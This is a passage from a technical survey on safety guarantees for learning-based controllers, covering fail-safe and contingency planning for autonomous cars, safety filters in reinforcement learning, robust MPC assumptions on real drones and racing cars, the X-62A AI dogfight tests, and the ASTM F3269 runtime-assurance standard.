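In ordinary traffic, the second planner always found an escape, so the guarantee did not reduce performance. The worst-case planner on its own never overtook and stayed behind a car travelling 7 metres per second below its target speed. In the emergency, the planner without a backup pulled out because the estimated risk of collision was low enough, and a few steps later it could no longer get back. The combined planner also began to pull out, but when its first planner could not find a solution, it returned to its lane, waited, and overtook later. Brüdigam and colleagues chose this emergency because it made the first planner cause a collision, which they say seldom happens even when other cars behave very unusually.

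The method also had no collisions in 1,000 simulations with random starting positions. The other cars kept a constant velocity, so these runs mainly show that the method can handle different traffic layouts. It was too slow on a desktop computer, where the two planners took an average of 0.11 and 0.15 seconds in ordinary traffic, a total longer than the 0.2-second time step. A car that misses the deadline can use its stored backup, which is safe but gives up the efficiency that the first planner was meant to provide.

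*Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Benciolini, Fink and colleagues, 2024) also handles drivers who break the assumptions. No guarantee is possible in that case, so the planner switches to the trajectory with the lowest probability of collision.

### Choosing when and how to escape

The escape can begin after more than one step. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff's planner finds the last point on the intended path from which the car can still escape, and attaches the escape there. The car may drive the combined path only after a verifier has checked it against every legal movement of the other road users. If the verifier rejects the next path, the car continues on the one it already has, including the escape at its end.

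To show that the intended path could come from any source, Pek and Althoff wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. They ran it on a real BMW with a foam car in its lane. The planner accelerated towards the foam car, and the escape stopped the BMW just in front of it. In other tests, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 drives, and checking a path took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios described in detail.

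The choice of escape affects how cautious the car has to be. Passengers prefer gentle braking, but a gentle stop takes longer, so other cars could reach more places. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses braking at 4 metres per second squared as a compromise. Stopping from 16 metres per second then takes 4 seconds, compared with 2 seconds at 8 metres per second squared. Another car that can accelerate at 8 metres per second squared in any direction could be 64 metres from its expected position after 4 seconds, but only 16 metres after 2, so the gentler stop requires the plan to allow for four times the distance.

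A plan can be shorter if it doesn't have to end at a standstill. *SanDRA*, in which a language model makes the driving decisions, gives the example of a motorway plan that ends by switching on an adaptive cruise control already proved correct.

### Plans that branch

A fail-safe planner waits until something goes wrong and then switches. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, contrast this with plans that prepare for several futures at once. Such a plan has one branch for each future, for example one in which the other car yields and one in which it does not. The branches share their first steps, because the ego cannot yet tell which future it is in. *RACP* (2024) writes the problem as

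$$\min_\tau\ J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\,J_{\text{branch}}(\tau_{t_b:T},\lambda),$$

where $\tau$ is the plan, $t_b$ is the time at which the branches separate, and $p(\lambda)$ is the predicted probability of future $\lambda$. A learned model can supply these probabilities. They appear only in the cost, so the plan keeps a worst-case guarantee if one of its branches is safe against the whole admissible control set and the planner enforces this as a constraint. Branches built only from likely or sampled behaviour, as in the tree planners that Qi and colleagues compare, do not provide this.

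The shared steps limit how much the controller can gain from the learned model. Suppose the ego is 50 metres from a crossing, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Another car will probably yield, which would let the ego drive straight through, but if it doesn't, the ego has to stop before the crossing. The ego needs 40 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for 10 metres, or half a second. If it takes longer to find out what the other car will do, it has to slow down in the meantime. The table assumes that it slows at a constant rate.

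| Time until the ego knows (s) | Braking until then (m/s²) | Speed at that moment (m/s) | Distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 31.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

This calculation does not use the predicted probability. The ego vehicle must be slow enough to stop whether the predicted chance that the other car will yield is 60% or 99.9%.

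A worst-case guarantee requires more than a confident prediction that the other driver will yield. Suppose that after 2 seconds the other car has stopped 10 metres before the crossing and can accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 2 seconds to reach the crossing. The ego needs 1.7 seconds to get all 5 metres of its length past the crossing, so it can go even if the other driver changes their mind. If the other car were still rolling at 5 metres per second, it could reach the crossing from the same point in 1.2 seconds. The ego would then have to keep braking, even though a good model might already put the probability that the driver was yielding close to 1.

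The learned model still affects how smoothly the car drives. A planner that expects the other car to yield can choose the gentlest braking that leaves both branches open, whereas a planner without branches would hold its speed for half a second and then brake as hard as it can. In simulations from *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters et al., 2023), planning in branches was more efficient than assuming the uncertainty would never resolve, and failures stayed below 1%. This gain depended on a good estimate of when the branches could separate. A fixed estimate performed worse, and a planner given the true time performed best.

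*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that branching helps only if the agent, before reaching an outcome it cannot undo, observes something that changes its best action. With a perfect simulator as the model, branching raised the success rate from 59% to 87% in a task with a locked door. In another task, it made no difference.

The same experiments illustrate why the worst case belongs in a constraint and not in the cost function. A planner that minimised the average cost over the possible futures succeeded in 87.5% of the locked-door episodes but fell into the trap in 17% of the episodes of a third task. Giving more weight to the worst futures reduced the falls to 4% but did not rule them out, and it lowered success with the locked door to 55%.

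### Training with the filter in place

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and no others, does not reduce performance in the long run, although guarantees of this kind are sometimes said to do so because the learned policy keeps running into their limits.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter passes or replaces it, and the policy learns from the result. A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so training can still find the best of them. Its output is always safe, so no policy can score higher than the best safe one. A learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in the filtered environment therefore also finds the best safe policy, and it never leaves the safe set while learning.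 In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, they saw no violations during training, and the final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered policies.

The theorem requires that training start in the safe set, that a perfect filter exist, and that the environment follow fixed rules. The last requirement excludes an opponent that changes its strategy as the ego learns. A filter that blocks some safe actions can permanently lower the best achievable score, because training cannot recover those actions.

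A planner that works with a safety filter can also predict when the filter will intervene. The planner in *SHARP* uses a learned model of a human driver's intentions to estimate how likely each plan is to trigger an emergency manoeuvre, and penalises the plan accordingly. When overtaking a distracted driver, for example, it leaves more room to avoid having to swerve. The emergency policy guards against every admissible action, so errors in the human model make the ride less smooth without making it less safe. In simulations with recorded human drivers, Hu and colleagues' planner improved average performance by at least 16% over one that had the same emergency policy and human model but did not plan ahead for interventions.

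### Safety to Competence

An opponent that plays to win breaks the assumption of fixed rules. Safety to Competence, a method that Wu and colleagues tested on racing four-legged robots, handles such opponents. By the theorem described earlier, if both players have perfect filters, no safe opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with four common ways of training for safety. They tested each of the four as trained, and again with the finished filter added only during play. Each version played 31,200 symmetric games against the others, with both robots trying to cross the field first.

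| Training method | Wins, no filter (%) | Wins, filter added later (%) | Safe games, no filter (%) | Safe games, filter added later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the game at any violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 75.9 | 89.2 |
| Violation budget in each update | 37.6 | 40.5 | 65.3 | 84.3 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 69.1 | 91.5 |

Safety to Competence, which uses the filter in both training and play, won 76.5% of its games and stayed safe in 90.0%. Its low exploitability (the 11-point gap mentioned earlier) is encouraging because some opponents played recklessly without a filter, a case the theorem does not cover.

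In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, because these policies kept proposing moves that the filter had to replace. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of three of the four policies, in one case from 68.1% to 46.0%. The policy trained with the filter had learned tactics that seldom triggered it. It also learned feints and sudden turns earlier in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the filter preventing falls.

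A real robot then played the attack-and-defence game against a person, ten times in each role. With the new policy, it scored in seven attacks and held the person off in seven defences. With the best alternative, it scored in five and held the person off in six. With so few games, chance could explain these differences, although the person also reached higher top speeds against the new policy and so probably tested it harder. One alternative never broke a safety rule when defending, but only because it moved passively across the field and let the person score every time.

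These results do not provide a worst-case guarantee, because the filter is a learned approximation. A neural network estimates which actions are safe, and its training is proven to converge only to a local solution. At each step, the filter tries a fixed number of times to find a safe action near the proposed one, and if it finds none, it uses a learned fallback policy. A perfect filter would have allowed no violations from a safe start, but one game in ten had a violation. Wu and colleagues leave a theorem for imperfect filters as an open problem. Even a perfect filter needs a safe set, and one may not exist in a small closed field against an equally fast opponent that is trying to collide.

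### Dense traffic and close contests

The main objection to all these designs is that the learned model never adds to the actions the ego is allowed to take. If no gap in dense traffic is safe against everything the other drivers could do, the ego stays out of every gap, however well it predicts the drivers' behavior. In a close contest, it gives up any position it cannot prove safe.

Defenders reply that the backup blocks less in practice than the size of the reachable sets suggests. Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route through dense afternoon traffic near Munich and later checked whether their verifier would have accepted the driver's inputs. In the worst of four drives, it rejected 101 of 6,157 inputs (1.64%), or about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. Nearly half of these rejections were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front.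 The unjustified ones made up 0.87% of all checks, and most arose because the verifier lacked the right-of-way rules, which an engineer could add. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an announcement by the Technical University of Munich, Althoff also reports that simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

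This evidence is good for ordinary driving, but the driver had the right of way on most of the route, and the verifier assumed that the other drivers would act legally. It would have rejected more if it had accounted for everything they were physically able to do.

A second reply is that the ego can start a manoeuvre before it is sure it can finish. Brüdigam and colleagues observe that people merge into dense traffic by drifting slightly towards the next lane until somebody leaves room. Their planner allows something similar because it needs a way back only from the next step, not a safe path through the whole lane change. If another driver opens a gap, the manoeuvre becomes provably safe and the ego completes it; otherwise, the ego returns to its lane.

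The backup can also be less restrictive if it is a strategy instead of a single path. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* gives the example of overtaking a slow car in the next lane. The slow car might stay there or move over, so within a few seconds its reachable set covers both lanes, and no fixed path past it avoids that set. But the car can't block both lanes at once, so the ego vehicle can plan to use whichever lane is left free, as long as it will see which one in time.

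The paper makes this precise by assigning a path $\sigma(f)$ to every possible future $f$. Each path has to avoid collisions only in its own future. If two futures are identical up to time $t-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the delay before the sensors register a change, their paths must be identical up to time $t$. At every moment, the ego follows the path for any future that matches what it has seen. The true future is one of these, and all their paths are the same so far, so the ego is on the path that is safe in the true future. The guarantee still covers the worst case as long as the list of futures includes the true one. Letting the path depend on what the ego has seen removes the same kind of pessimism that planning with feedback removed for the windy cart.

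Other designs use a smaller bound. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) calls a robot "safe modulo fault" if it stays safe forever with any person who meets certain responsibilities, such as acting to avoid an accident when the robot behaves within an agreed range. The smaller bound gives the robot much more room to move in dense traffic. The proof has the same form as before, but the bound now assumes that people meet these responsibilities, so the guarantee does not cover anyone who ignores them.

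None of these approaches helps when every available strategy fails against some admissible action. In the crossing example, a driver who keeps rolling slowly forward can hold the ego vehicle back for as long as they like, even if they always yield in the end.

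## What breaks the guarantee on real machines?

A backup plan is safe only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes. For the windy cart, the proof assumes that gusts never exceed 0.1, that the controller knows the cart's exact position and computes each input instantly, and that no plan may exceed the limits. Real machines rarely meet all these assumptions. Engineers have a standard repair for each assumption that fails, and most of these repairs widen the tube.

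### Disturbance bounds from finite data

Engineers usually estimate the disturbance bound from recordings. Suppose they record 1,000 independent gusts on the cart and take the largest as the bound. The chance that a stronger gust arrives in the next 1,000 steps is 50%, because the largest of all 2,000 gusts is equally likely to be among the recorded gusts or the later ones. With 10,000 recorded gusts, the chance is still 9%. The usual fix is to add a margin to the largest recorded value, which widens the tube.

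Another problem for robots is that their sensors do not measure disturbances directly. Benders, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation*, searched for the combination of disturbances and sensor errors that best explained the recorded flights of a simulated quadcopter. If the drone appears a centimetre off course, the cause could be a disturbance or a sensor error, and the data alone cannot settle which. They therefore assumed known limits on the sensor errors, for example from a datasheet. Their first estimates of the disturbance bounds were often wrong by a factor of about 100. After two rounds, most were fairly close to the true values, which they knew only because the drone was simulated.

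The margins calculated from these bounds were too conservative, so Benders and colleagues replaced them with margins based on how far the simulated drone strayed. This made the controller usable, but the new margins cover only errors like those in the calibration flights. They argue this is reasonable because the calibration flights were more aggressive than the later ones. The drone then passed an obstacle and stayed inside its tube. They also mention an earlier robust planner that flew a real quadcopter safely, but with extra margins of more than half a metre.

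A safety filter can cause disturbances that the recordings do not contain. If a learned controller keeps steering towards a limit and the filter keeps turning it back, the input switches rapidly between their commands, which is called chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, warn that an error bound fitted to smoother motion may not hold during chattering. In their tests on a small real drone, a standard predictive filter made the drone swing by 16.3 centimetres near the limit. Minimising the corrections over the next ten steps, instead of only the next one, reduced the swing to 3.6 centimetres. The multi-step filter has to simulate the learned controller ten steps ahead, and it intervenes earlier.

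An optimiser can also choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (Bongard, Jank and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a racing car model, in which more throttle pressed the rear tyres harder onto the road, giving them more grip. A real car's suspension reacts too slowly for this, and the extra throttle would spin the wheels. The team switched the effect off in the model whenever the car's sideslip exceeded 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees). A more accurate model allows smaller margins, which matters in racing because the margins reduce the track width and acceleration available to the controller. The team tested the controller in a detailed simulation.

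Some racing controllers do without a proven tube. One controller compared in *CAPE* (2026) estimates a single error radius while driving and adjusts its distance from the track edge to match. This takes little computation, but the radius can grow from one step to the next, so the shifted-plan proof does not apply.

### Errors in the estimated state

The tube proof for the cart uses the cart's true position, but a real controller has only an estimate. Suppose the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05. With a gain of −1, the feedback corrects the measured error instead of the true one, so the largest true error along a fixed plan rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The measured error can reach 0.2, so the limit on the planned input falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

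For more complicated machines, the standard fix uses two tubes. One bounds the distance between the planned and estimated states, and the other bounds the distance between the estimated and true states. Benders and colleagues prove recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for such a controller. But in their simulation, the position sensor's error never exceeded 0.05 millimetres, which is far better than any outdoor positioning system can achieve.

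Laboratory tests often avoid the problem with motion-capture cameras, which track the robot from outside. In *Reproducible hierarchical model predictive control for autonomous and safe mobile robot navigation*, Benders (2026) used such a system to fly a real quadcopter around obstacles on a map drawn in advance. The problems he leaves for future work include moving obstacles and noise, drift and delay in onboard sensors.

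There is less evidence of safety for robots that rely on their own sensors. *FAITH* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that avoids boxes using a laser scanner and a learned safety filter. The scanner updates 10 times per second and the controller 50 times, so the controller uses each scan for about five steps, or a tenth of a second. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in that time. The hardware tests were demonstrations without safety statistics and did not measure the effects of scanner noise or delay. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real drone flew down a cluttered hallway without breaking its original limits, but it slightly left the smaller set its filter was meant to keep it in. The paper attributes this to model errors and changing observations.

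A wider tube covers small errors in an obstacle's position, but not a failure to detect the obstacle. To cover that failure, the planner has to allow for obstacles it hasn't detected, as it does for a pedestrian who might be hidden behind a van.

### Delays and missed deadlines

If an input takes effect one step late, another gust hits the cart before the controller's correction takes effect. The standard fix is to predict where the cart will be at that point and plan from there. The prediction cannot include the gust in between, so with a gain of −1 the largest error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the limit on the planned position falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

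Solving the planning problem can also take too long, especially on a small onboard computer. Benders compared a single planner with a pair, in which a slow planner looks 2.5 seconds ahead and updates twice per second. A fast planner follows the resulting path, looking half a second ahead and updating 20 times per second. The table gives average times for a complete control step.

| Planner | Time allowed (ms) | Laptop simulation (ms) | Computer on the drone (ms) |
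|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 50 | 8.4 | 46.8 |
| Slow planner of the pair | 500 | 5.2 | 37.7 |
| Fast planner of the pair | 50 | 3.4 | 24.1 |

The single planner met its deadline easily on the laptop but sometimes missed it on the drone. It could run only by planning no more than 0.4 seconds ahead, and it took 35.1 seconds to reach its goal. The pair always finished in time and reached a more distant goal in 8.1 seconds. But the version that flew assumes an exact model, so its proof does not cover the real drone. Benders tested the robust version only in a simulation that left out rotor drag and the time the motors take to change speed.

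When the solver is late, engineers can fall back on the shifted plan. They can also replace the solver with a neural network. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) uses a network to approximate a filter for a model of a miniature racing car. The car needed a new input every 20 milliseconds, but the exact filter took about 500 milliseconds. With the network, the guarantee depends on a bound on the network's error.

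Hardware tests of such networks can be impressive without providing that bound. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy a robust tube MPC controller and used the network to fly a 750-milligram robot. The network ran on a desktop processor, taking only a few microseconds per update, and motion-capture cameras supplied the robot's position. The robot performed ten flips in 11 seconds. In five flights through wind of 1.6 metres per second, its typical position error was 4.6 centimetres, about 60% more than in still air. Hsiao and colleagues built the tube from simulations with randomly sampled disturbances, so the tube has the same weakness as a bound taken from finite data.

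A robot can stay upright even when a solution arrives late. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a predictive filter on an external computer chose safe footholds for a four-legged robot, while a separate policy running at 50 hertz kept it balanced. The robot stayed stable when the filter was slow, and it completed every hardware run. However, a balanced robot may still step on an obstacle that has moved since the filter last chose a foothold.

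### Between one sample and the next

MPC usually checks constraints only at the sampling times. A drone flying at 2 metres per second and sampled every 50 milliseconds travels 10 centimetres between checks, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle even though both sampled positions are clear. An extra margin of 5 centimetres prevents this, because every point on the drone's path is within 5 centimetres of a sampled position. With half a second between samples, the margin would have to be half a metre.

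Benders reduces this burden by building an obstacle-free region around each straight segment between planned positions. The segments must be short, because a long one may cut through the corner the drone is trying to fly around. When he tried longer time steps to save computation, the single planner could not find a way past an obstacle.

Disturbances also act between samples. In the robust version by Benders and colleagues, the feedback runs continuously between planning updates, so the proof covers the motion during that time. This requires that the fast feedback and the state estimate it uses never stall. In their simulation, the planner ran 100 times per second and the feedback 500 times.

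### Constraints that can give way

To keep the planning problem solvable, engineers often let the solver exceed a limit by some amount, called slack, and add a penalty for it. Suppose the cost $(z-1.5)^2$ is lowest at a point beyond the end of the cart's track, and the limit of 1 has slack $s$. With a penalty of $9s^2$, the best plan goes to 1.05, breaking the limit even though a plan within it exists. With a penalty of $9s$, the best plan stops at exactly 1.

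For a convex problem like the cart's, a large enough linear penalty keeps the slack at zero whenever the original problem has a solution. This repair preserves the guarantee as long as the other assumptions hold. If they fail, the controller still has an input to apply, but that input may be unsafe. In Benders' tests on the real drone, the single planner had a safety margin of 0.1 metres around obstacles, but its slack reached 0.15. The drone avoided a collision because the excess occurred only at the end of the predicted path, a part the drone never flew.

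*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes another case, a learned filter on a simulated racing car. The filter's optimisation problem had a solution at all 74,590 steps for which the solver's status was recorded, but the problem allows violations of the limits on the car's state, at a penalty. At 3.5 metres per second, the car crashed in 1 of 200 runs both with and without the filter. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres lost grip, which reversed the predicted effect of steering, and the filter steered the car into the wall. The paper concludes that preventing this requires a filter that plans further ahead.

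The best-known hardware test of a predictive safety filter also used soft constraints. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues fitted one to a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter ran 80 times per second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. It kept the car on the track while a person deliberately swerved towards the walls, and while a neural network learned to race by copying an MPC controller. By the fifth round of training, the filter hardly had to intervene.

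The theorem behind the filter did not strictly apply to these drives. The model included no disturbances, and the solver could exceed the track limits and the terminal set. The terminal set was invariant only on stretches of constant curvature, not where one bend meets the next. Tearle and colleagues considered this adequate in practice because the feedback handled the changes in curvature well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predictive filters work on a fast machine, but it does not establish a worst-case guarantee.

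Later work has extended the method to harder manoeuvres and larger vehicles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) used a filter to correct a learned planner for a drifting car, but only in simulation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned filter on a full-size car with a human driver on a closed course. Nobody could compute that car's exact safe set, so the paper measured the filter's accuracy against a larger neural network trained for longer.

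Filters on small drones have greatly reduced violations without eliminating them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports five trials with a drone flying a figure of eight. Standard reinforcement learning had a constraint violation rate of 47.7% during training, while the best filtered version had 2.7%.

### An AI pilot against a human pilot

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for research. In tests with DARPA, the US military's research agency, learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and practised defensive manoeuvres before attacks. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the aircraft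 came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the controllers had taught themselves to dogfight and that the results of the first fights are classified.

The publicly described safeguards are much simpler than robust MPC. A safety pilot for the programme told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that the team had not changed the aircraft's "safety trips", which intervene when a measurement crosses a set limit. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, mentions rules for stopping a fight, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. A 2022 hazard analysis of a neural-network flight controller, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists similar criteria for separation, smooth flight and avoiding another aircraft's jet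 wash.

Fixed limits suited this programme because they did not depend on how the learned controller worked. The team could keep changing the controller without changing the trips, much as a predictive filter's proof still holds after the controller is retrained. The safety pilot said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

The Edwards statement says that the flights "prove" that such AI can be used safely in aerospace, but "prove" here means a successful demonstration, not a mathematical proof. Even if all 21 flights were safe, the failure rate could still be about 13% per flight. An altitude limit also cannot guarantee separation from an opponent that can manoeuvre freely. Two jets flying towards each other at 200 metres per second each close a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.5 seconds. A worst-case guarantee would need a bound on what the other pilot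 might do in that time, and an escape that works against every move within that bound.

In later flights, the X-62A's AI also locked onto crewed jets itself, which people had done in the earlier tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The AI now used live data from onboard sensors, so a proof about such a system would also have to cover sensor errors.

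### What the standards ask for

The main aviation standard for this kind of arrangement is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It describes runtime assurance, in which trusted components monitor a function not developed to traditional aerospace standards, which could be a neural network, and keep its behaviour within safe bounds. This is an alternative to showing at the design stage that the function itself is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including some from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the standard. The version they discuss was written for unmanned aircraft, while the title of the 2021 edition refers to aircraft in general.

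AI Standards Hub's summary of *ASTM F 3269* lists requirements for setting the safe boundaries and deciding what the runtime-assurance system must cover. The trusted components must also meet a design assurance level, which a safety assessment sets according to the harm their failure could cause. This level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check them.

A robust MPC proof would help meet the first of these requirements by showing that a safe continuation exists from every state inside the boundary, for every disturbance in the set. It would not meet the second, because it does not show that the software implements the mathematics correctly, that the solver finishes in time or that the sensors stay within their error bounds. A fixed altitude limit has a much weaker theorem behind it but is far easier to check.

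Engineers can reduce the amount of software that needs this assurance by separating the software that searches for a plan from the software that checks it, as Pek and Althoff do. The solver, like the neural network, then doesn't have to be trusted, but the checker, the backup, the state estimate and the brakes or control surfaces still do.

For road vehicles, a robust MPC proof could take its disturbance set from the minimum assumptions about other road users in IEEE 2846. A planner that relied on a smaller learned set would not meet the standard if that set excluded behaviour the standard requires it to consider. This would be true even if the driver ahead had braked only gently so far. A proof that used the full set would still need separate evidence about perception.
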